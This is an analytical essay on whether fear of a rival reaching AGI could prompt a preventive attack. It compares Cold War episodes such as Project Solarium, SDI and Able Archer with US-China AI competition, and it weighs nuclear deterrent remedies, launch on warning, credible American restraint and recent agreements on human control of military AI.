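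Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953 and reconsidered American strategy. That summer, three teams developed competing policies in an exercise called Project Solarium. The *Memorandum to the National Security Council* by its executive secretary, James Lay (1953), summarizes their work. One team, Task Force A, was told to assume that time favored the free world, because Soviet power would decline if the West stayed strong. It concluded that the economy could support a high level of military preparedness for ten years or more, at a long-run cost of about $40 billion a year.

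Eisenhower was less sure. In September 1953 he wrote to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that an indefinite arms race might drive the country to war or dictatorship. In that case, Americans might have to ask whether they owed it to future generations to "initiate war at the most propitious moment that we could designate". Powell later described this motive for war, the cost of deterrence.

Preventive war never became official US policy. A National Security Council paper of June 1953 rejected both preventive war and isolation. In May 1954, a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested that the government consider deliberately bringing on a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a serious threat. Eisenhower did not take up the idea, and in August he told reporters he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed preventive war.

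In a December draft policy, planners at the National Security Council (1954) accepted that only a negotiated agreement or large-scale military action could stop the growth of Soviet nuclear forces. They ruled out starting military action as unacceptable to the United States and its major allies, and the Council repeated this judgment in a later paper. The planners also warned that Soviet leaders might start a war if they thought the United States was bent on one.

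By this time, fear of nuclear retaliation was a stronger reason for restraint. The planners thought the Soviet Union could already do serious damage to the United States and would almost certainly be able to strike a crippling blow within about five years. But they expected that the United States could still do equal or greater damage in return if it protected its forces. Americans were losing their safety from attack, which is a smaller loss than losing the ability to retaliate.

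### What Soviet leaders feared in 1983

On March 23, 1983, President Reagan announced a research program to develop defenses against Soviet missiles. The program became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars". In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig reconstructs the Soviet response from internal documents. Soviet leaders immediately accused Washington of trying to take away their ability to retaliate after an American first strike.

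American offensive weapons made this fear more reasonable. The United States was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, from where they could reach the western Soviet Union within minutes. It was developing the MX, a very accurate intercontinental missile with ten warheads. According to pimpale, a secret American study in 1983 found that, under generous assumptions, the MX might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. The US Navy was also tracking many Soviet submarines.

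The MX was a smaller threat in practice. The United States planned to deploy 100 missiles, which would have carried only 1,000 warheads, and eventually deployed 50.

Soviet officials also gave SDI less attention in private than their public alarm suggested. Podvig found that they did not at first grasp the program's scale. The state commission that oversaw the defense industry planned about 20 meetings for the third quarter of 1983, and none of them concerned SDI.

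### RYAN

In May 1981, nearly two years before Reagan announced SDI, KGB head Yuri Andropov told his officers to look for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. Soviet military intelligence joined the alert, which was known as RYAN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". Andropov became the Soviet leader in November 1982 and was in power when Reagan announced SDI.

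Much of what is known about RYAN comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for British intelligence. Moscow asked its officers there to watch for lights on late in government buildings and for unusual blood drives. Gordievsky said that many of these officers did not expect an attack but reported alarming details anyway, because Moscow had asked for them. Soviet leaders could then mistake the reports for evidence of danger.

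RYAN was meant to warn of an attack, perhaps early enough for Soviet forces to preempt it by striking first. But the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviewed the episode for the White House in 1990, also described a KGB computer model whose logic was closer to prevention. The model scored overall Soviet strength against an American score of 100. Its designers considered 60 safe, but by 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to about 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB would warn leaders that it could no longer guarantee the country's security, and the board reported a claim that a Soviet attack might follow within weeks.

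If that claim is true, the Soviet Union came close to tying a decision to go to war to a measured decline in its power. But the evidence for the claim is thin, and nothing public shows that Soviet political leaders had agreed to act on the model's score.

### Able Archer

From November 7 to 11, 1983, NATO headquarters staff practiced procedures for using nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. In the scenario, a conventional war in Europe escalated. Relations were already very tense. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner on September 1, and on September 26 a Soviet warning system had falsely reported the launch of several American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the report was a mistake.

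During the exercise, Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Moscow also wrongly told its intelligence officers abroad that American bases had gone on alert. General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief for US air forces in Europe, noticed the Soviet activity but advised against raising the American alert level. His advice may have kept the two sides from alarming each other further.

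American officials later disagreed about how dangerous this had been. Intelligence analysts concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders had not believed war was imminent. The advisory board decided in 1990 that the analysts had been too confident, and that the United States might have put its relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger" without realizing it.

The historian Simon Miles disputed the board's view in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020). Using East European archives, he argued that Soviet and allied intelligence services knew Able Archer was an exercise and that RYAN was not yet a working warning system. The board had not seen these Soviet-bloc records, though it did have secret American intelligence. Many of the Soviet leadership's own records remain closed. The public evidence better supports the claim that Soviet forces went on limited alert than the claim that the government was about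 to launch its missiles.

Even in the most alarming account, the danger was that Soviet commanders would mistake an exercise for an attack. Nothing suggests they were considering a war to stop SDI. A state that fears losing its deterrent may therefore become more dangerous in a crisis without planning a preventive war.

### Cheap countermeasures and arms control

Soviet scientists gave their leaders a reason to wait. Shortly after Reagan's speech, the defense industry set up a commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov to study lasers and other directed-energy weapons. It concluded that even prototypes were unlikely to be deployed before about 2000, some 17 years away.

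The Soviet defense industry still wanted a Star Wars program of its own, and the government approved one in July 1985. The program combined mostly existing projects on missile defense and space weapons. It aimed to have the technology ready by 1995 in case the country needed to deploy a defense.

Soviet leaders lost interest in matching SDI as they learned how cheaply they could defeat it. In October 1986, two days after Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev failed to reach a deal at Reykjavik, the Politburo asked for faster work on countermeasures. The resulting plans, approved in 1987, included shorter-burning engines, missiles that rotated so that lasers would heat them less, better decoys, and weapons to attack American satellites. In one design, a missile would split into as many as ten upper stages while its engines were still burning, giving the defense more targets. According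 to Podvig, most of these projects used proven technology and were relatively inexpensive.

The Soviet Union planned the missile countermeasures for a future in which arms control failed or the United States abandoned the treaty limiting missile defenses, so it did not put them into service. But the countermeasures made Soviet leaders confident enough to negotiate. In early 1987 Soviet officials removed experiments from a test spacecraft because they might have looked like weapons tests. That December the two countries agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles, including the Pershing II, even though SDI continued.

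Some American writers credit SDI with forcing the Soviet Union to make concessions. Podvig argues that it made negotiations harder and strengthened the Soviet officials who favored confrontation. His main source is the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defense industry. They are good evidence of what the Soviet Union planned to build but weaker evidence of what Andropov privately feared in 1983.

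### How the cases compare with AGI

The table compares the two cases with a fast AGI forecast, using pimpale's estimate of how long a sufficient AI lead would take to produce a disarming capability.

| | United States, 1949–1954 | Soviet Union, 1983–1987 | Fast AGI forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | Safety from nuclear attack | Ability to retaliate | Ability to retaliate |
| Certainty | High | Low after technical review | Disputed |
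| Time before the loss | About 4 to 10 years | About 17 years or more | 2 to 5 years |
| Main retaliation an attacker would face | Conquest of Western Europe, then growing nuclear damage | Thousands of American warheads | The rival's existing nuclear forces |
| Other remedies | More weapons and stronger alliances | Countermeasures and arms control | Uncertain if AI outpaces countermeasures |

American leaders were fairly sure their advantage would shrink, but they expected to keep their deterrent. Soviet leaders might have lost theirs, but they had good reason to doubt that this would happen and many years to respond. A government is most likely to launch a preventive attack over AI if it is certain that it will soon be unable to retaliate, and neither the American nor the Soviet government was certain of that.

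A government might also find it harder to tell when AI had become dangerous. An essay published by the Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, points out that American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet atomic test by collecting radioactive particles, but some senior American officials still doubted the result. No comparable test would reveal that a rival had superintelligence. The essay suggests that such uncertainty could make states less willing to strike first, but could also lead them to build more weapons and spy more aggressively.

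### Did deterrence work, or was it never tested?

These cases can be read as evidence that nuclear deterrence works even on frightened governments. Soviet leaders in the 1980s deeply distrusted the United States and thought it might be trying to disarm them, yet they did not attack a country with thousands of warheads on submarines they could not reliably find. The United States studied a first strike during the Berlin crisis of 1961 and rejected it. The Soviet Union hinted in 1969 that it might destroy China's small nuclear force, but it did not attack.

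Alternatively, the danger may never have been great enough to test deterrence. The Soviet Union did not need to risk war over SDI once its scientists had found cheaper ways to counter it. The United States refused to attack in 1950, when it had little reason to fear Soviet nuclear retaliation, so something else must have restrained it. Fear of retaliation may have added to that restraint later without being necessary for it.

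Both readings predict peace, so the absence of war cannot show which is right. Two peaceful outcomes are also weak evidence that the risk was low.

The reasons officials gave are more informative, and they mostly support the second reading. Nitze's team doubted that an attack would win the war, and Soviet planners thought they could preserve their deterrent without attacking. Fear of retaliation probably mattered more in the Soviet case, but it wasn't the only reason not to attack in either case. Soviet leaders took four years after Reagan's speech to approve the countermeasure plans, whereas a state threatened by AI would have two years under pimpale's lower estimate.

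## How can a state restore confidence in its deterrent without attacking?

A frightened government would compare an attack with the cheapest other way to make itself secure, as Soviet leaders did when they planned countermeasures to Star Wars. In the starting case of the break-even test, an attack on a rival's AI program is worthwhile if it adds less than 5 percentage points to the chance of nuclear war. Suppose China could first cut the chance of American domination from 20 to 5 percent by building decoys and keeping more submarines at sea. An attack would then remove less danger, so it would be worthwhile only if it added less than 1.25 points to the chance of nuclear war.

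### What China fears and why it is building

The *New York Times* review of more than 100 Chinese studies gives the most detailed public picture of China's fears about AI. Stanciuc reports that Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the newspaper that Beijing thinks AI will make it much harder for China's missiles to survive. Jacob Stokes of CNAS said that the American lead in advanced chips adds to the worry.

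The Chinese prediction that AI could cut American decision time to 90 seconds matters partly because mobile launchers survive by driving away. In the earlier example, an attacker whose warheads arrived 60 minutes after the last sighting needed 101 of them to be sure of destroying one launcher in open country. If 25 of those minutes were spent deciding, and AI cut that to 90 seconds, the attacker would need only 37.

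Fear of AI cannot have started China's nuclear buildup, because China began building its new silos in 2020, before the current race toward AGI. In a 2023 article in *International Security*, Henrik Hiim, Taylor Fravel and Magnus Langset Trøan concluded from Chinese military writings that China was responding largely to American missile defenses, precise conventional weapons and what Chinese experts saw as a growing American willingness to use nuclear weapons in a limited way. Other analysts think China also wants to discourage the United States from defending Taiwan. American reassurance could slow the buildup if China mainly fears for its deterrent, but it would do much less if China wants the weapons for leverage over Taiwan.

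In July 2026 China launched a long-range missile from a submarine. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) counts this as China's third missile test in the Pacific, after tests in the 1980s and 2024, and notes that China's motives remain uncertain. China is also testing AI that could help its missiles evade defenses. This would help only missiles that had survived an attack, so it would address a different weakness than the silos and submarines do.

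### What each remedy would cost

China can take several steps without American help. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Remedy | How soon it could help | New danger |
|---|---|---|
| More warheads | Years, at about 95 more a year | The United States adds warheads too |
| More silos | Several years | Pressure to launch on warning |
| More launchers and submarines away from base | Days to weeks | Accidents and false signs of an attack |
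| Decoys | Months to a year | Rivals cannot count the real weapons |
| Launch on warning | Months, if satellites and silos are ready | Nuclear war caused by a false alarm |
| New delivery systems | Usually several years | Weaker human control |

China would have to add about 95 warheads a year to reach 1,000 by 2030. Its new silos are a sensible response to better tracking because they don't depend on hiding. An attacker that assigned two warheads to each of the 320 silos would use 640, more than a third of those the United States has deployed. It would also use warheads on empty silos if it could not tell which ones were loaded.

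But the United States can respond by loading more of its stored warheads onto missiles, which would give it more warheads to aim at the silos. It has been free to do so since February 2026, when New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired without a replacement. Perry World House lists Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern about China's buildup among the main obstacles to extending the treaty.

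Sending out launchers and submarines works faster. In the earlier peacetime example, China kept 10 percent of its 132 intercontinental missile launchers hidden, and about 17 survived an attack. If it kept 40 percent hidden, about 46 would survive under the same assumptions. Routine patrols would also make a crisis less tense, because American analysts would be used to seeing launchers leave their garrisons.

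The patrols would add to China's deterrent only if the crews had nuclear warheads or could get them quickly. China now stores nearly all its warheads apart from its missiles, which makes an accident or an unauthorized launch less likely. Leaders in Beijing would have to give up some control over the warheads to be safer from an American attack. Decoys avoid this problem and are cheap, but they work best when the rival knows little about them. If American analysts could not tell 300 launchers from 132 launchers and 168 decoys, they might plan for 300 launchers.

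### Launch on warning as a remedy

Launch on warning, which means firing missiles before an attacker's warheads land, could protect China's silo-based missiles even if the attacker knew exactly where they were. The Pentagon's 2025 report on China's military describes steps toward this capability. In December 2024, Chinese forces fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training center. The report also says that Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an incoming missile within 90 seconds of its launch, and that a command center can receive the alert within three or four minutes. These abilities do not prove that China has adopted launch on warning as a policy.

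A missile from the continental United States takes about 30 minutes to reach China. If the alert came four minutes after launch, Chinese leaders and crews would have about 26 minutes to check the warning, decide and launch. If an American submarine fired from nearby and its missile arrived in ten minutes, they would have six. Launch on warning is therefore least useful against a surprise attack from close range, which is the kind China has most reason to fear.

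The danger from false alarms grows over time. Suppose China had two serious false alarms a year and its officers recognized each one with 99.9 percent reliability. Over 20 years, China would have about a 4 percent chance of launching by mistake. That is close to the 5-point limit on added nuclear risk in the starting case of the break-even test, so a step taken to ease the fear of war could be nearly as dangerous as the attack it replaced.

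AI might speed up warnings of an attack, giving leaders more time to think. But Michael Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that engineers would have to train such a system on simulated attacks, since there are few real ones. An enemy might also fool or hack the system. If a government trusted it completely, it might employ fewer watch officers, and there might be nobody to question a false alarm as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983.

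### New ways to deliver a weapon

New delivery systems can avoid whatever an attacker has learned to find or shoot down. Uncrewed submarines and bombers could stay on patrol for months or years, and Horowitz thinks this could make retaliation more reliable for a country with few nuclear weapons. Russia's Poseidon underwater drone is the best-known example, although experts disagree about how close it is to deployment.

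A submarine without a crew has nobody aboard to notice that an order makes no sense. It could also be out of contact for long periods, so its owner would have to choose between trusting software and risking that the submarine never received an order. American commanders decided against an uncrewed B-21 bomber. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who led the Air Force's nuclear forces, said he wanted a person aboard, particularly for nuclear missions.

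### Why insecure states may use AI more dangerously

Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania and a former Pentagon official, argues that a state confident in its second strike is less likely to use AI in dangerous ways. It can wait for a slow but reliable warning because enough of its weapons will survive if it waits too long. A state that expects to lose its weapons or leaders within minutes gains more from automation, and may accept software it doesn't fully trust. North Korea and Pakistan might therefore be more inclined to automate than the United States.

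Confidence in AI matters too. Horowitz describes three stages in the use of a new technology. At first, people often expect too much of it and accept its advice without checking. After accidents, they may trust it too little, even as it improves. With experience, their expectations come closer to what it can do. He considers the first stage the most dangerous for nuclear forces. A government might adopt AI for nuclear warning during this stage because it thinks waiting is too dangerous.

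If Horowitz is right, the United States could endanger itself by becoming too good at finding Chinese submarines. The tracking might help in a war, but it could also lead China to automate its warning system or let more officers launch weapons, which would put American cities at greater risk from a Chinese mistake.

The argument is plausible, but Horowitz acknowledges that there is little evidence yet about how militaries will use AI in nuclear forces. Russia doesn't fit the argument well, since it has long had thousands of warheads yet has pursued the Poseidon underwater drone and crewless bombers. Horowitz suggests that Russia relies more on nuclear weapons because its conventional forces are weaker than America's. Authoritarian governments may also want automation because they often distrust their own officers, and AI could reduce the number of people a leader must rely on to launch. A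 more secure deterrent might therefore reduce China's interest in automation without ending it.

Most militaries also want control over their nuclear weapons and test new systems carefully, so even an insecure government has a reason to reject unreliable AI.

### Whether the stronger side can promise restraint

China would have less need for these remedies if it believed that the United States would not use AGI to threaten its survival. Patell and Guest call this policy "restraint" and examine how the United States could make it believable. They identify two obstacles, which they call the "power shift" and "type shift" problems.

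An American promise not to dominate China is believable only if the United States would lose more by breaking it than it would gain. The power shift problem is that penalties large enough to restrain the United States today may seem trivial once it has AGI. Damage to its reputation might not be enough, because a dominant United States would depend less on other countries. Spending money to show good intentions would not help either, because an American government that planned to dominate China would be especially eager to avoid a Chinese attack before AGI arrived, and so would spend as readily as a peaceful one.

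The type shift problem is that a government's intentions can change. A president may sincerely promise restraint, but a successor may not share that view, and the president's own aims may change once domination becomes possible. In Patell and Guest's model, China refrains from attacking only if

p ≤ c / V

where p is the chance that a restrained American government becomes aggressive, c is what China would lose by attacking now, and V is what it would lose if the United States dominated it. The model assumes that an attack would remove the danger completely.

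Suppose an attack would add 5 percentage points to the chance of nuclear war and do China no other harm, and domination would be half as bad as nuclear war. China would then accept a risk of domination of up to 10 percent (0.05 / 0.5) before attacking. If each American presidential election had a 5 percent chance of bringing an aggressive government to power, the risk would be just under 10 percent after two elections and about 14 percent after three. China could therefore rely on the promise if it expected to catch up before the third election. If an attack would instead add 40 points to the chance of nuclear war, China would accept a risk of up to 80 percent. A weak promise can therefore be enough when an attack already carries a high risk of American nuclear retaliation.

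China's doubts about American AI would also help. In the earlier example, a 60 percent chance at each of three steps put the danger of domination at about 22 percent. If the United States reduced only the third probability, that it would use its power against China, to 25 percent, the danger would fall to 9 percent, below the 10 percent limit. But if China were 95 percent sure that domination was possible, and 95 percent sure that the United States would then achieve it, the United States would have to reduce the third probability to about 11 percent. The United States can demonstrate restraint most easily before it has a clear lead.

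### How restraint could become more believable

Some measures would make it harder for one president to abandon a promise. Congress could require the president to consult it before any first strike, including one with new weapons that put no American troops in danger. AI companies could add respect for other countries' sovereignty to the documents that set out how their models should behave, and the government could adopt rules for removing that instruction. Patell and Guest think such measures might work together, although none would be enough alone.

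The promise would have to cover private companies as well as the government. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, as evidence of American state power even though a company, Google DeepMind, had built it. China would also have to verify that the United States had no secret data centers training models without the restriction. Even a model that refused to design weapons might help build a successor that would design them.

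Patell and Guest also suggest giving another country collateral that the United States would lose if it broke its promise. For example, American companies could keep many of their AI chips in a country that the United States does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked China. Losing the chips would hurt the United States, but perhaps not much if it already had AGI, and it might be able to take them back by force.

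A more ambitious proposal is an "active shield", a weapon that its owner can use only after an enemy attacks. If most new American weapons worked this way, China would have less to fear from them. But the United States might fake an attack to make the sensors unlock its weapons, and China might hide a real attack to keep them locked. A restriction that is easier to design, such as disabling the weapons inside Chinese territory, would make them less useful for retaliation.

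Announcing such safeguards could backfire. If the Pentagon introduced special rules for weapons designed by AI, China might conclude that those weapons were about to arrive.

### RAND's proposals

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. Mazarr accepts that promises alone would not be enough, because the two countries trust each other too little, so each would also keep up in AI, watch the other closely and protect its own society from AI-enabled attacks. Mazarr calls this combination "Resilient Equilibrium" and offers it as an alternative to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

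Part of Mazarr's plan is to hide, spread out and defend AI infrastructure so that a single attack could not destroy it. Each country would also keep enough ways to retaliate that the other could not expect to attack unpunished. This resembles protecting missiles for a second strike, but hidden AI projects may worry a rival more than hidden missiles do. If China cannot see an American data center, it cannot easily tell how close the United States is to AGI. Hiding data centers could therefore make a rival more afraid, even though it makes an attack less effective.

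In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, David Frelinger and Karl Mueller (2026) put more weight on surviving the transition to AGI, whoever gets there first. Under their strategy, the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces. They do not ask either country to slow down, so the strategy would not depend on Chinese cooperation or intrusive inspections.

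A lagging state could use the same strategy. If China could keep its AI programs running after an attack and protect its nuclear forces from American AI, it would have less reason to strike first. But some defenses would look threatening. An American system that intercepted Chinese missiles could protect the United States from a Chinese attack, but it could also stop China's retaliation after an American one. Defenses for AI data centers and command networks would be less likely to look threatening.

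Mazarr expects AI to improve in many uneven steps, giving no country a sudden opportunity to dominate the others. In February 2026 Mazarr also wrote that most reports found Chinese experts did not see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. The *Times* review in November suggests that confidence about the general AI race may not extend to China's nuclear forces. Both accounts may be right, because military researchers can worry about missile survival while other experts expect gradual progress in AI.

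### What the United States and China agreed

The two governments have made some progress on AI, but the most relevant statements differ in how firmly they commit anyone.

| Date | Statement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Principle endorsed by Presidents Biden and Xi |
| September 2026 | Create a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications | Announced by both governments |
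| November 2026 | Humans should always be involved in military decisions using AI | Remark by the US Treasury secretary |

The September agreement came from Xi's visit to Washington. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. Xi urged Trump to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs on the technology, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

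After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on November 20 that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions using AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). "Involved" could mean that a commander makes every important decision, or that someone merely approves a list of targets chosen by a machine.

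AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes more precise rules that US and Chinese experts proposed in a dialogue run by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants to prohibit AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. Jiang also proposes a shared definition of human control and a military hotline for AI incidents. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

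A hotline might let Washington explain that a cyberattack was an accident before Beijing responded. But during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Chinese officials refused to answer American calls. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University argues that Chinese officials avoid such conversations until their leaders have agreed on a response, which may take days. A hotline would help in a fast crisis only if China authorized someone to answer immediately.

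These agreements and proposals mainly address accidents and decisions made by machines. They would not stop an American president from using AI to find China's submarines and then personally ordering an attack. A ban on all cyberattacks against nuclear command would protect China better, but would be hard to verify.

Human control over nuclear launch may also be hardest to secure in the states where it matters most, those unsure they could retaliate after a first strike. Horowitz warns that such states may be less willing to rule out automatic retaliation, because they fear losing their leaders before anyone can give an order. A more secure deterrent could therefore make an agreement on human control easier to reach.

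### If AGI advances faster than nuclear forces can adapt

Building more weapons would be too slow a response to a sudden improvement in tracking. In the earlier example with 100 hidden weapons, the average number surviving fell from ten to one when the attacker's chance of destroying each rose from 90 to 99 percent. If that happened within a year, China would need 1,000 hidden weapons to bring the average back to ten by building alone. Adding 900 at 95 a year would take more than nine years.

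Remedies that China had prepared beforehand could still help. It could store decoys that American AI had never encountered, train crews to disperse in different ways and build communications links that did not depend on software. China could do all of this without knowing exactly which American weapon it would face. But a much more capable AI might quickly defeat any one of these measures, so China would benefit from several kinds of protection that fail for different reasons.

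A government that had not prepared would be left mainly with dangerous remedies, such as adopting launch on warning, giving more officers permission to launch, or arranging automatic retaliation. Horowitz notes that fear of faster warfare could create incentives for the first two, but also that nuclear war plans already allow for crises with little time to decide. Faster progress might make AI warning systems reliable sooner, but a government that felt vulnerable might deploy them before its engineers had enough experience with them.

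A sudden American breakthrough would also weaken promises, because Washington could gain more by breaking its word and there would be less time for inspections or new institutions. Mazarr acknowledges that a single sharp threshold could force a country to face possible strategic defeat, changing the incentives on which Resilient Equilibrium depends. Restraint might still work if China were unsure that the breakthrough was real, or thought it could catch up soon.

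The United States and China could also try to prevent such a gap by keeping their AI capabilities roughly equal or by not building superintelligence. Patell and Guest treat these as alternatives to restraint. Either would require the leading state to give up some of its advantage before it knew how large that advantage might become. The AI incident channel and the statements about human control do not require the United States to do this.
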